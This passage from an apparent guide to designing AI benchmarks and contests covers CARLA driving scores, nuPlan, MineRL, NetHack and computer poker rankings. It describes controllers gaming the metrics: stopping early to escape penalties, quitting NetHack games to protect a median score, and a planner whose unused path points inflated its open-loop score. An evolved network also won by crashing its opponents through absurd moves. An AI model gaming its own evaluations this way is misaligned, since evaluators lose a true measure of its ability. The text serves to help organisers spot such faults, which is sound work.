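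| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.03 / 0.17 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.12 / 0.25 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.17 / 0.33 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.33 / 0.44 |

The car from the 10-kilometre example now scores higher by finishing. With c at 0.7, its score, averaged over the random number of collisions, is 25.7 if it finishes and 21.8 if it stops at five kilometres. No stopping distance chosen in advance beats finishing as long as infractions occur randomly at a constant rate and every coefficient is 1 or less, as all of CARLA's are.

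A controller doesn't have to decide in advance whether to stop early, however. Suppose a car has driven the first five kilometres without a collision and has 50 points. If it continues to the finish, the expected number of collisions is 2.5 and the expected final score is about 43.6, so stopping is better. A car that has hit three vehicles by that point has only 16.1 points, and its expected final score if it continues is 21.7. A controller that tracks its collisions would therefore stop after a clean start and continue after a bad one, which is the opposite of what an organiser would want.

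The remaining gain is small because the car in this example has only an 8 per cent chance of a clean first half. Stopping there whenever its record is clean raises its expected score from 25.7 to about 26.2. A car with a clean record gains nothing by stopping early if it averages fewer than about 2.4 such collisions over the whole route. The controller would also have to keep its own record of infractions. Its motion sensor could probably detect a hard collision, but a car that runs a red light has often failed to detect the light.

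The new formula can also rank a reckless driver above a timid one. A car that finishes after five collisions with vehicles scored 7.8 under version 2.0 and scores 22.2 under version 2.1, while a car that drives perfectly but gets stuck a fifth of the way along scores 20 under both. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the revised penalty as a strong incentive to complete the route, but argues that avoiding collisions is still central to a high score. Collisions have the highest coefficients and can stop a car from getting any further. Other benchmarks have adopted the formula, including *Safety2Drive* (2025), a collection of dangerous driving situations.

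### Counting infractions per kilometre

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair, the normalised driving score. It multiplies route completion by the coefficient I, so the penalty depends on how often a car commits infractions rather than on its total number of infractions. If a car keeps driving at the same standard, the coefficient stays the same and the score rises in proportion to the distance covered.

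With the original factors, this means that a single accident lowers the score very little on a long route. A car that hits one pedestrian in 10 kilometres has an I of 0.5^(1/10), or 0.93, and scores 93 if it finishes. The team therefore multiplied every factor by 0.2 in their own tests, which reduces the factor for a pedestrian from 0.5 to 0.1 and for a vehicle from 0.6 to 0.12. The same car then scores 79.

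With these harsher factors, a driver that watches its record also no longer gains by stopping early, at least in the example. If the organisers calculate the score route by route, a car with no infractions at five kilometres still has 50 points but can expect about 62 if it finishes. On the real validation routes, the controller that had scored 1.08 by driving on and 3.73 by stopping early has a normalised score of 2.12 when it drives on. Multiplying the averages reported for the early-stopping version gives only about 1.3.

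Later work on long routes has used the normalised score. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports a score of 28.6 for its planner, which learned by imitating a hand-written expert driver that scores 61.55. The planner completed 90.6 per cent of the distance and the expert 92.4 per cent, so they would have looked almost equally good on route completion alone.

Shorter routes avoid the problem in another way. Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one staged situation. A car gains little by stopping on such a route, because it can't accumulate many infractions before the end. But short routes also make the task easier. The controller by Zimmerlin and colleagues scored 5.6 on the long secret routes and 84.21 on Bench2Drive, where it had also seen the test towns during training.

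### What slow driving costs

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplied completion by a penalty, as version 2.0 does, but did not penalize slow driving. Renz and colleagues explain that most controllers therefore drove very slowly, because this gave them more time to react to other road users. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, the cars were so slow that pedestrians hardly mattered.

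TransFuser, one of the leading controllers under version 1.0, scored 66.32 on that version and 0.58 when Renz and colleagues applied it unchanged to version 2.0. The new staged situations account for part of that fall, so the fall alone is weak evidence about speed. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024), which describes an early top entry to version 2.0, warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable.

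In version 2.0 the organisers began comparing each car's speed with that of nearby traffic. Each time the car completes a quarter of its route, the simulator can multiply its score by a factor as low as 0.7, depending on how much slower than the traffic it was. Under the rule as published, a car that stops before the end of the first quarter never faces this penalty. The best entries in 2024 completed less than a fifth of the distance on average, so their developers had little reason to worry about it.

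Bench2Drive's organisers leave slow driving out of the driving score and report it separately under the name "efficiency". They also relax the time limit. Researchers have published results under both sets of rules, and the choice makes a large difference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-NeXt*, give their controller a score of 65.89 with slow driving counted. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list 73.86 for the same controller under Bench2Drive's own rules. Published figures for older controllers show that the gain varies widely:

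| Controller | Slow driving counted | Slow driving reported separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |

Hydra-NeXt leads DriveAdapter by 23 points under the first set of rules but by less than 10 under the second. VAD and UniAD swap places, and ThinkTwice goes from level with VAD to 20 points ahead of it. The figures come from several papers, and the relaxed time limit also helps slow cars finish, so the speed penalty cannot explain the whole difference. Still, readers need to know which rules each paper used to tell whether one controller is better than another.

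Wang and colleagues use the speed penalty to explain why SafeDrive, a cautious planner, did worse on Bench2Drive than its excellent safety ratings elsewhere would suggest. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their data, because they took SafeDrive's score from the version of the rules without the speed penalty. Caution may still have hurt SafeDrive in other ways, perhaps by making it run out of time.

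Organisers can remove an infraction from the score by giving it a factor of 1. Longest6, a benchmark based on version 1.0, does this for stop signs, as *LangProp* (2024) explains. The original PlanT planner matched the expert driver's performance on Longest6, but Gerstenecker and colleagues, who built its successor, write that the original did not obey stop signs.

### Adding up two kinds of test

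The 2023 nuPlan challenge tested planners, which are controllers that propose a car's path for the next eight seconds. Its simulator draws on 1,300 hours of recorded human driving, split into 15-second scenes, and the contest used the simulator in three ways.

The organisers ranked entries by their average score on three tests. One was an open-loop test, in which the simulated car follows a recording of a human driver regardless of what the planner proposes. The planner scores well if its proposed path is close to the one the driver took. The other two were closed-loop tests, in which the planner drives the car and is scored on collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one of these tests and react to the traffic in front of them in the other.

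Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that changes that improved either the open-loop or the closed-loop score often lowered the other. They started with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula published in 2000 that makes a car follow the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. Cutting the model's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

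They also trained a small neural network that received only the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route. It achieved the best open-loop score in their comparison without any information about other vehicles. Over eight seconds, a human driver mostly follows the lane at a speed that can be predicted from the car's recent motion, and an open-loop test always puts the car back where the human was. In closed-loop driving, nothing corrects the network's small errors, so they accumulate until the car leaves the road.

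Dauner and colleagues won the challenge, ahead of 24 other teams, by giving each kind of test its own part of the planner. One part drives the car using hand-written rules. It runs the Intelligent Driver Model with five target speeds and three positions across the lane to produce 15 candidate paths. It then simulates each path for four seconds, rates them with a formula very similar to the contest's closed-loop score, and picks the best. If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

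The other part is a neural network that adjusts the chosen path to look more like a human driver's. It changes only the points more than two seconds ahead. The simulator steers and controls speed using only the first two seconds of a path before the planner proposes a new one, so the network's changes never affect how the car moves. They do affect the open-loop score, which compares all eight seconds with the human's path.

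The team's results on their own validation scenes show how much this was worth. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other three:

| Planner | Closed-loop, reactive traffic | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Open-loop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 76 | 38 | 63.7 |
| Network that ignores traffic | 54 | 50 | 86 | 63.3 |
| Winner's rule-based part alone | 92 | 93 | 42 | 75.7 |
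| Complete hybrid planner | 92 | 93 | 84 | 89.7 |

The network added 14 points to the average without changing the driving. On its own, the rule-based part would have driven just as well as the winner but probably finished outside the top four, because the fourth-placed team scored the equivalent of 82.9.

Dividing the path at two seconds also worked best. When the team let the network adjust every point, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the reactive closed-loop score fell to 58. When they let it adjust only points more than three seconds ahead, the driving stayed the same, but the open-loop score dropped to 72.

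The first two rows of the table show a more basic problem with the average. The Intelligent Driver Model and the network that can't see other cars have about the same average, although one drives far better. In the challenge, the organisers' version of Urban Driver, a learned planner, averaged 75 and their version of the Intelligent Driver Model averaged 59, even though the Intelligent Driver Model scored higher in both closed-loop tests.

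Whether the winning design was an exploit is debatable. Entries were supposed to forecast well as well as drive well, and the team's did both. The team also published its method. It argues that an eight-second forecast of one human's path is a poor measure of planning, and suggests evaluating forecasts only over the roughly two seconds that affect the driving. *Challenge design roadmap* advises putting separate questions in separate tracks, which would also have worked here.

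The mixed score also influenced what people concluded from the contest. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the nuPlan benchmark, concludes from the results that hybrids of learned and hand-written methods appear to be the most effective. This is correct for the overall score, but the paper notes that the best closed-loop planner was mostly rule-based, and in the winning entry the learned part did none of the driving. The closed-loop scores have limits too, since rule-based and hybrid planners scored lower in the more realistic traffic of *nuPlan-R* (2025).

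### Scoring bad drivers before launch

Organisers can catch many of these faults before a contest opens by scoring a few drivers whose quality they already know. They should write down how they want these drivers to rank, then run them all and compare the results. The set should include at least a car that never moves, a reckless one that drives to the end regardless of what it hits, and an ordinary one run twice, once to the end and once with an early stop.

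The following table does this on paper for a 10-kilometre route on which the only infractions are collisions with other vehicles. It adds a careful car that gets stuck. The last column uses factors multiplied by 0.2, as Zimmerlin and colleagues did:

| Test driver | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised, original factors | Normalised, harsher factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
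| Reckless: finishes with 10 collisions | 0.6 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary: finishes with 4 collisions | 13.0 | 26.3 | 81.5 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary: stops at 5 km with 2 collisions | 18.0 | 20.8 | 40.8 | 21.4 |
| Careful: no collisions, stuck at 2 km | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Version 2.0 fails because the ordinary driver scores higher by stopping. The normalised score with the original factors fixes that but gives 60 points to a car that hits something every kilometre. The other two columns rank the drivers more sensibly, although an organiser who cares most about safety might still object that a driver with four collisions scores higher than one with none.

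CARLA multiplies by distance, so a stationary car scores zero in every column. When organisers subtract penalties instead, a stationary agent can outscore one that moves. In the warehouse contest from the first section, each collision subtracts five parcels from the score, so a cart that delivers 40 parcels with nine collisions scores −5, while one that never moves scores zero. nuPlan's organisers addressed this by severely penalising failure to make progress.

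The organiser should test drivers that stop early at a range of fixed distances, and others that decide based on the car's record, such as stopping after a clean first half. Version 2.1 passes the first test but can fail the second. The tests should use an infraction rate that is realistic for the expected entries, because a formula that works for good drivers can still reward bad ones for stopping early.

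Calculating a reckless driver's score by hand isn't enough. A collision may leave the car stuck against a wall, or it may barely affect the score because the simulator fails to register it. Only a run in the simulator will show which happens.

Organisers can use a driver that gets no information about its surroundings as a baseline. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that one such network, AD-MLP, scores 18.05 on Bench2Drive without completing a single route free of infractions. A score of 20 there is therefore very little evidence that a controller can drive well.

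Testing a driver known to be good can reveal whether a contest scores good driving too low. When Dauner and colleagues made nuPlan's simulated car follow the recorded human's path, it scored 94 with recorded traffic but only 80 with reactive traffic, where it finished 12 points below their rule-based planner. Part of the reason is that the simulator's control sometimes drifts off the path it is given. The human's path also can't adapt when the surrounding cars behave differently than in the recording. An organiser should find out how much of the gap comes from the simulator before treating the score as a measure of driving.

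## Setting limits on knowledge, training and computing time

A controller's skill can come from what its maker programs in, what it learns in training, or a search through possible moves during the contest. When organisers restrict one of these sources, entrants put more effort into the others, so the limits help determine whether a contest tests programming, learning or search.

### Minecraft on a training budget

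The MineRL contests ran each year from 2019 to 2021 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Entrants had to build a controller that finds a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials from a world made of blocks and craft them into tools. The controller receives a 64 by 64 pixel image from the player's viewpoint and a list of the items it is carrying. It acts 20 times a second for up to 15 minutes.

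An agent earns points the first time it obtains each of 12 items in an episode, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. A complete episode earns 1,571 points, and an entry's score is its average over 100 or 200 episodes. The average depends heavily on rare successes. An episode that ends with an iron pickaxe earns 547 points, while one that ends with a crafting table, the fourth item, earns 11. An agent that reaches the pickaxe once in 50 episodes and otherwise gets nothing scores about as much as one that stops at the crafting table every time.

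Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) proposed the contest in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* because the best-known learning systems needed so much practice that fewer and fewer researchers could work on them. The organisers therefore limited each entry to 8 million steps of practice, about 110 hours of play, and supplied more than 60 million recorded steps of people playing to make up for the limit.

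*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the two rounds of the first contest. In the first round, teams trained their own controllers, and a committee read the code of the best ones. In the second, 13 finalists submitted training programs. The organisers ran each program for six days from random starting weights, with altered actions and with surface textures that no entrant had seen. They also deleted any file larger than 4 megabytes to stop teams from submitting trained networks, although a network of under a million weights would still have fitted.

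The rules also barred entrants from writing their own knowledge of Minecraft into a controller, for example by programming it to switch behaviour once it had collected a certain number of logs.

The team CDS won with 61.61 points, ahead of mc_rl with 42.41, and no team found a diamond. Because practice was scarce, the recordings became valuable, and seven of the top nine teams used them. The mc_rl team trained only on the recordings, without any practice. The contest therefore tested how well a program learns from people at least as much as how well it learns by trial and error.

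The organisers found the limits on steps and training time easy to enforce. Entrants asked many questions about the ban on knowledge, and the committee spent more hours than expected looking for hand-written behaviour. The rules did allow teams to reduce the set of possible actions, and all of the top nine did so, for instance by removing actions that human experts almost never used.

### Disguising the game

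In 2020 the organisers tried to make hand-written knowledge useless as well as forbidden. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* explains that they trained one network to turn each action or inventory into 64 numbers and another to turn the numbers back. Controllers received and sent only these numbers. An entrant who knew that logs make planks could not write that as a rule without knowing which numbers meant "log" and which meant "make planks".

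The rules also banned hand-made rewards, actions and observations. A hand-made reward supplies knowledge, since a designer who gives points for approaching a tree is telling the controller that trees matter. Entrants could reward a controller for curiosity but not for finding a particular object. The controller could learn when to switch between behaviours, but entrants could not set the conditions themselves. Each training program was limited to 8 million steps, as before, and four days on one graphics processor.

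Several teams got around part of the disguise by sorting the actions in the human recordings into clusters of similar ones and having their controllers choose only among the clusters. Two of the leading teams used 120 and 150 clusters. This gave a controller a short list of useful actions, much as hand-picking had done in 2019, but the list came from the data, and the same method could work in another game.

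The disguise did not cover the image, and every entrant still knew that the game was Minecraft. The organisers think this influenced the designs. For example, several teams divided the task into stages, which suits a game where each tool depends on the previous one.

The top nine teams averaged 16.42 points in 2020, down from 25.84 in 2019. The disguise may not account for the whole drop, because the organisers also shortened the training time and teams sent in fewer entries during the pandemic. However, the 2020 average includes a winning entry with 72.51 points that the organisers later disqualified for breaking the rules, as Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*. Without that entry, the top score is 39.55 and the average is about 8.4, counting teams with no points as zero.

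The disqualification shows the limits of technical safeguards. The organisers had disguised the game and retrained every finalist's agent themselves, yet their account of the 2020 contest still lists the disqualified team as the winner.

### One task under two sets of rules

In 2021 the organisers kept the restricted contest and added an open track. Entrants in the open track could use any method and any hardware as long as they did not modify the game. Their controllers received actions and inventories in readable form.

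| Contest | Main limits | Best score | Second-best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 million steps, no hand-written behaviour | 61.61 | 42.41 |
| 2020, after the disqualification | The same, with actions and inventory disguised | 39.55 | 13.29 |
| 2021, restricted track | As in 2020 | 76.97 | 22.97 |
| 2021, open track | None on knowledge or training | 645.55 | 442.38 |

The same two teams took the top two places in both 2021 tracks. X3 won the restricted track with 76.97 points and came second in the open one with 442.38, nearly six times as many. WinOrGoHome came second in the restricted track with 22.97 points and won the open one with 645.55, or 28 times as many.

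WinOrGoHome's open entry used reinforcement learning with a lot of help from the team, which designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and wrote a more detailed reward. Training used 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the restricted budget. The controller found a diamond in 21 of its 100 episodes, and the open track was the first in any MineRL contest to produce a diamond. X3 wrote almost all of its open entry by hand and used learning only for chopping down trees. That entry found a diamond in about one run in ten.

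X3 uses scripts for tasks that are easy to program and learning for tasks that are easy to learn. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that a programmer can handle crafting with a single if-then statement. Crafting is hard to learn because the agent needs to craft a wooden pickaxe only once per episode, and 8 million steps cover only about 450 full-length episodes. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program, but a learning agent gets plenty of practice at it.

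### NetHack with any method allowed

NetHack is a dungeon game that draws its maps in text symbols. To win, a player has to descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and carry it back up. Every game has a new dungeon, and a player whose character dies cannot restart from a saved position.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that was open to any kind of program. The organisers ranked all entries together but also gave separate prizes for the best neural entry and the best symbolic entry (one that uses hand-written rules and no neural network). They ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. In the final test, each entry played 4,096 games with a rotating set of starting characters.

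No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. Symbolic programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Even that entry, by the team RAPH, was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing equipment. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) report a more than fourfold gap between symbolic and neural entries, possibly because they did not count the hybrid as neural.

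Hambro and colleagues point to long-term strategy to explain the gap. A programmer can write a routine for finding a particular town, for example, and decide when the controller should use it, but a learner rarely discovers such a plan in a game with 113 possible actions and few rewards. A lack of training does not explain the gap, because a team from the company Kakao Brain, whose entry was purely neural, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, four times as many as WinOrGoHome used in Minecraft.

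The form of the input may also matter. NetHack gives a program exact symbols for what is on the map, whereas in Minecraft the program has to recognise objects such as trees in a small image. That might be why a learned controller won the open Minecraft track but none came close to winning in NetHack, though nobody has tested this directly.

Piterbarg and colleagues later recorded AutoAscend's play, including which strategy it was following at each moment, and trained networks on the recordings. Their best network beat earlier fully neural ones by 127 per cent in median score when it learned only from recordings, and by 25 per cent when it could also practise. It still fell well short of the best symbolic programs, and they found that larger networks and more data would not close the gap.

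### Quitting while ahead

A controller's median score doesn't depend on how high its better games score. An entry with a median of 5,000 points can raise it by getting more of its bad games past 5,000, but not by turning a 20,000-point game into a 200,000-point one. Valkyries and samurai usually scored far more than tourists and healers, so entrants had good reason to concentrate on keeping the weak characters alive.

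Some programs stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters, even though nobody can win the game there. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that does not explore soon runs out of food.

Some programs quit a game once they had passed a certain score. The final test gave an entry about a day for its 4,096 games, or 21 seconds per game if it played them one after another. Continuing a good game used up time without raising the median score, which decided the ranking. Together, the time limit and the ranking rule rewarded programs for abandoning their most promising games, though each rule seems reasonable on its own. The second-best symbolic entry ended 44 per cent of its games by quitting, and the best neural entry ended 46 per cent that way.

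The organisers had some reason to use the in-game score, since high scores usually go with good play. Winning human players average 6.98 million points. But a player can win with as few as 12,200, and some experts deliberately try to win with a low score. The contest ranked entries first by games won, but this did not help because they were all so far from winning that no realistic improvement would have led to a win. Hambro and colleagues suggest that future contests reward achievements along the way.

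Researchers now often use a measure of progress, at least alongside the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for instance, reports both, although its agent still trains on the score. Its progress measure comes from BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games. According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the measure uses either how deep the character has gone or how much experience it has gained, whichever shows more progress. Each level corresponds to the share of human games reaching it that were later won. The people who got that far were probably better players than the program, so a progress figure of 20 per cent does not mean that the program has a one in five chance of winning.

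In BALROG's early tests, the best language model averaged 1.57 per cent. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report that the best episode on the leaderboard has since reached 20.61 per cent, the highest of five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave an older model, GPT-5.6, a searchable log of everything it had seen and done, and its best first game reached 25.66 per cent. When it could play the same dungeon five times and keep its log, its best game reached 40.8 per cent. These are best results, so they are a poor guide to a typical game and cannot be compared with the median scores of 2021. Still, language models have clearly made a lot of progress in NetHack, although they have not yet won it in these tests.

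Language models also make a ban on prior knowledge hard to enforce. Fox and colleagues note that a model probably knows NetHack's conventions before it plays. An organiser can stop entrants from writing game rules into a controller, but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from text.

### Choosing between bans and open entry

The best argument for a ban is that it makes progress in learning easier to see. The MineRL organisers observe that a contest that runs for several years tends to reward growing knowledge of one game, which reduces the role of new methods. Between 2020 and 2021, the best score under the restrictions nearly doubled, from 39.55 to 76.97, although agents were given no more practice and the game was still disguised. Better learning methods plausibly explain the rise. In an open contest, a few more hand-written rules could have produced a similar one.

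Organisers need to set aside resources to enforce these limits. Someone has to read the code, and the boundary between a general method and a piece of game knowledge is often unclear. Retraining the finalists also takes time. In 2019 it delayed the results because each program had to train for a fixed number of days on a particular type of machine, so the organisers could not speed it up with better hardware.

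An open contest is easier to run, and it is the only kind that can show whether learning is competitive at all. If the NetHack organisers had banned symbolic programs, RAPH's entry or a purely neural one would have won, and readers might have taken its score for the state of the art. An open track can also attract beginners. MineRL received 1,190 submissions in 2021, up from 490 the year before, and Kanervisto and colleagues attribute the increase to the open track and better tutorials.

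They recommend running an open track alongside a restricted one, with larger prizes in the restricted track or an earlier deadline in the open one, so that entrants have a reason to move on to the harder task. This seems right to me as a default for organisers with the resources to run both, but two tracks still leave open how much knowledge and training each contribute to the results. WinOrGoHome's open entry had more of both than its restricted entry, so we cannot separate their effects from the 28-fold difference alone.

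Organisers could find out by testing the two missing combinations: hand-made actions and rewards with only 8 million steps of practice, and the disguised game with unlimited practice. They could do this without opening two more tracks by asking the winners to rerun their entries under each condition and publish the results.

### How a time limit can favour search

A learned controller does most of its computing before the contest, while a search program does most of it during play. A search program needs a forward model, a program that takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation. If the organisers supply one, even a beginner can enter a search program that looks several moves ahead.

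ColorShapeLinks, a contest on a board game similar to Connect Four, is a simple example. Each piece has a shape as well as a colour, and a player can win by lining up four pieces of the same colour or the same shape (Fachada, 2021). The contest software gives each controller a copy of the board on which it can try moves, undo them and check for a winner. In the main track, controllers had 0.2 seconds per move on one processor core.

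A player has up to 14 possible moves, two shapes in each of seven columns. Suppose a program can examine a million positions a second, or 200,000 within the 0.2-second limit. It could check all of the roughly 38,000 sequences of four moves, but not all of the roughly 538,000 sequences of five. With ten times as long, it could check five moves but not six. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique for skipping lines of play that cannot affect the decision, could extend the search to about eight moves within the original limit under ideal conditions. A small change to the time limit therefore matters much less than how well the search is written.

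Eita Aoki won the main track with a compact way of storing the board and Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the most promising lines of play. In a second track, the organisers set the board size and other details by public lottery after the deadline. The winner there was a highly optimised program using minimax, a classic search method that assumes the opponent always replies with its best move. The contest drew only six entries, so its results show what the rules encouraged but not whether a well-trained network would have done better.

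The General Video Game AI competition was at first even harder for learners. In *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition* (2016), Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues describe how controllers played games that their programmers had never seen, with 40 milliseconds per action and a forward model, a simulator provided by the organisers. Nobody could train for an unknown game, but a search program could start looking ahead immediately, and a tree-search controller won. The organisers later opened a learning track without the forward model. This rule stops a search program from winning simply by using the organisers' simulator, though it does not guarantee good learned controllers.

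A time limit can also apply to the whole test. In Flatland, a contest on a simulated railway, each controller has to get many trains to their stations without the trains blocking one another, even when some break down. At first, the organisers gave each controller a fixed set of railways to complete. In the deciding round in 2020, each controller had eight hours to get through as many railways as possible, each larger than the last. Slow controllers lost points because they reached fewer railways.

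Planners still won under the new rule, despite the apparent advantage of learned controllers, which do not have to work out a new plan for every railway. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best entries used planning methods from operations research, although several learned ones were promising. The winning team found a workable plan quickly, improved it while time allowed, and repaired it when a train broke down. The rule seems to have helped fast planners against slow ones more than it helped learned controllers against planners. Kanervisto and colleagues cite Flatland among the contests with a separate track for learned controllers, which are often weaker than the alternatives.

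Organisers who want to favour learning would have to make search difficult as well as slow. The TORCS races did this by setting a 10-millisecond limit and providing no copy of the simulator. But if the real task allows several seconds of planning, such a short limit may simply exclude the best solution.

### Who loses when a program crashes

A time limit needs a penalty for exceeding it. In ColorShapeLinks, a controller loses the match if it takes too long, crashes or returns an invalid move. Without some rule of this kind, a losing controller could avoid defeat by crashing.

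However, a strict rule can make an entrant lose games because of occasional delays. A player makes up to 21 moves in a game of ColorShapeLinks, so a program that exceeds the limit on one move in 200 will forfeit about 10 per cent of its full-length games. Entrants therefore have to search for less time than the rules allow. The TORCS organisers chose a milder penalty, in which a late controller repeats its previous action.

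A crash rule can also give entrants a reason to make their opponents crash. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of noughts and crosses on an infinite board, with five in a row to win. Most of them wrote search programs, but one evolved a neural network. The network could output extremely large coordinates, and it evolved to win many games by playing absurdly far away at the start. The opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

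The network won by making its opponents run out of memory, although it had not learned to play noughts and crosses well and had no information about their memory limits. Evolution kept whatever won. The rules did not limit the size of the board, so the network exploited them without breaking them.

A better program could have stored only the occupied squares, so an organiser who wants to test robust programming might reasonably let the result stand. In a contest about playing strategy, the organiser should prevent the problem, but the usual safeguards are not enough. A memory cap for each program, like the one in Halite, protects the organisers' computer but makes this attack easier, because the opponent runs out of memory sooner. Requiring each move to be within, say, 20 squares of an existing piece would stop the attack and hardly affect normal play.

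Organisers can look for similar problems before the contest by having a test program play extreme but legal moves against their baselines. They should also record why each match ended and publish how many wins came from crashes, timeouts and normal play. If most of an entry's wins come from crashes, the organisers can investigate before awarding a prize.

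## Choosing opponents and turning matches into a ranking

When entries play one another, the organisers need a rule for turning the match results into a ranking. Two sensible rules can produce different winners from the same results. Even under a single rule, the winner can change when another entry joins, although the leading entries play exactly as before.

### One table, two winners

Suppose three entries play each other in a betting game where one player's gain is the other's loss. E plays safely and beats both rivals by a little. X is an exploiter, which looks for an opponent's mistakes and takes risks to profit from them. W is weak.

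| Entry | Against E | Against X | Against W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | – | +5 | +10 | 15 |
| X | −5 | – | +60 | 55 |
| W | −10 | −60 | – | −70 |

If the organisers add up winnings, X comes first by 55 points to 15, although it lost to E. If they instead repeatedly remove the last-placed entry and recount until one remains, W is eliminated first and E then beats X.

Suppose someone enters a copy of W. E gains another 10 points and X another 60, so the totals become 25 and 115 and the gap grows from 40 to 90. Every further copy of W widens the gap by 50. Copies of E narrow it, since each takes 5 points from X, but there would have to be ten Es before they finished ahead of X.

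An entry like E, which beats every rival, is never eliminated because its total is positive in every round. Totals in a game of this kind always sum to zero, so the last-placed entry can't have a positive total. The rule doesn't give this protection when every entry loses to at least one other.

### Computer poker under both rules

The Annual Computer Poker Competition used both rules for most of its history. It ran from 2006 to 2017, according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), and its entries played versions of Texas hold'em. As in the card-game contest, each pair of programs replayed the same cards with the seats swapped. The organisers wiped the programs' memories before the replay, according to Rubin and Watson's *Computer poker* (2011). The "total bankroll" ranking ordered entries by their total winnings, and the "instant run-off" repeatedly removed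 the entry that did worst against those remaining.

The two-player no-limit contest of 2008 closely resembles the example above. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) gives the results, in small bets won per hand:

| Entry | Average against all rivals | Average without Ballarat |
|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | 1.378 | −0.618 |
| BluffBot | 1.023 | 0.251 |
| Hyperborean | 0.954 | 0.367 |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | – |

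Tartanian2 lost to both BluffBot and Hyperborean by about 0.6 small bets per hand, but beat the University of Ballarat's entry by 5.4, more than twice either rival's margin against it. The organisers ranked this game by run-off, so Tartanian2 came third and Hyperborean first.

In the limit game, where players may bet only fixed amounts, GS4-Beta led nine entries on total winnings but lost four of its eight matches. A version of Hyperborean won all eight of its matches but came third on winnings. One of those wins was effectively a draw, since the margin was 0.002 small bets per hand with a margin of error of 0.014. Without the two weakest entries, GS4-Beta would have fallen from first to fifth on winnings.

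Entrants built different programs for the two rules. In *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI*, Gibson (2012) explains that his group at the University of Alberta prepared for the run-off by approximating a Nash equilibrium. In a fair two-player game, an opponent can at best break even in the long run against an equilibrium strategy. Poker is too large to solve exactly, so the group merged similar hands and bet sizes to make a smaller game and solved that approximately. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports that the most successful entries in two-player no-limit poker all had this basic structure.

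A near-equilibrium program is designed for the worst-case opponent, so it wins less from a weak player than it could. Rubin and Watson contrast it with an exploitive program, which wins more from weak players but becomes vulnerable itself, especially when its model of the opponent is wrong. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Tartanian team at Carnegie Mellon University, told the poker magazine Card Player that ranking by total bankroll mostly measures play against weak opponents, while ranking by elimination mostly measures play against strong ones.

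The placings largely support his view. The Computer Poker Research Group (2010), Gibson's group, lists different winners under the two rules in both two-player games that year. In no-limit, Tartanian4 won on total bankroll and Hyperborean won the run-off. In 2012, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, Little.Rock won the no-limit total by taking a lot of chips from some of the weaker entries, while Hyperborean won the run-off without losing a match. Waugh (2017), an organiser, reports in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* that PokerBot5 came second on total winnings but fifth in the run-off.

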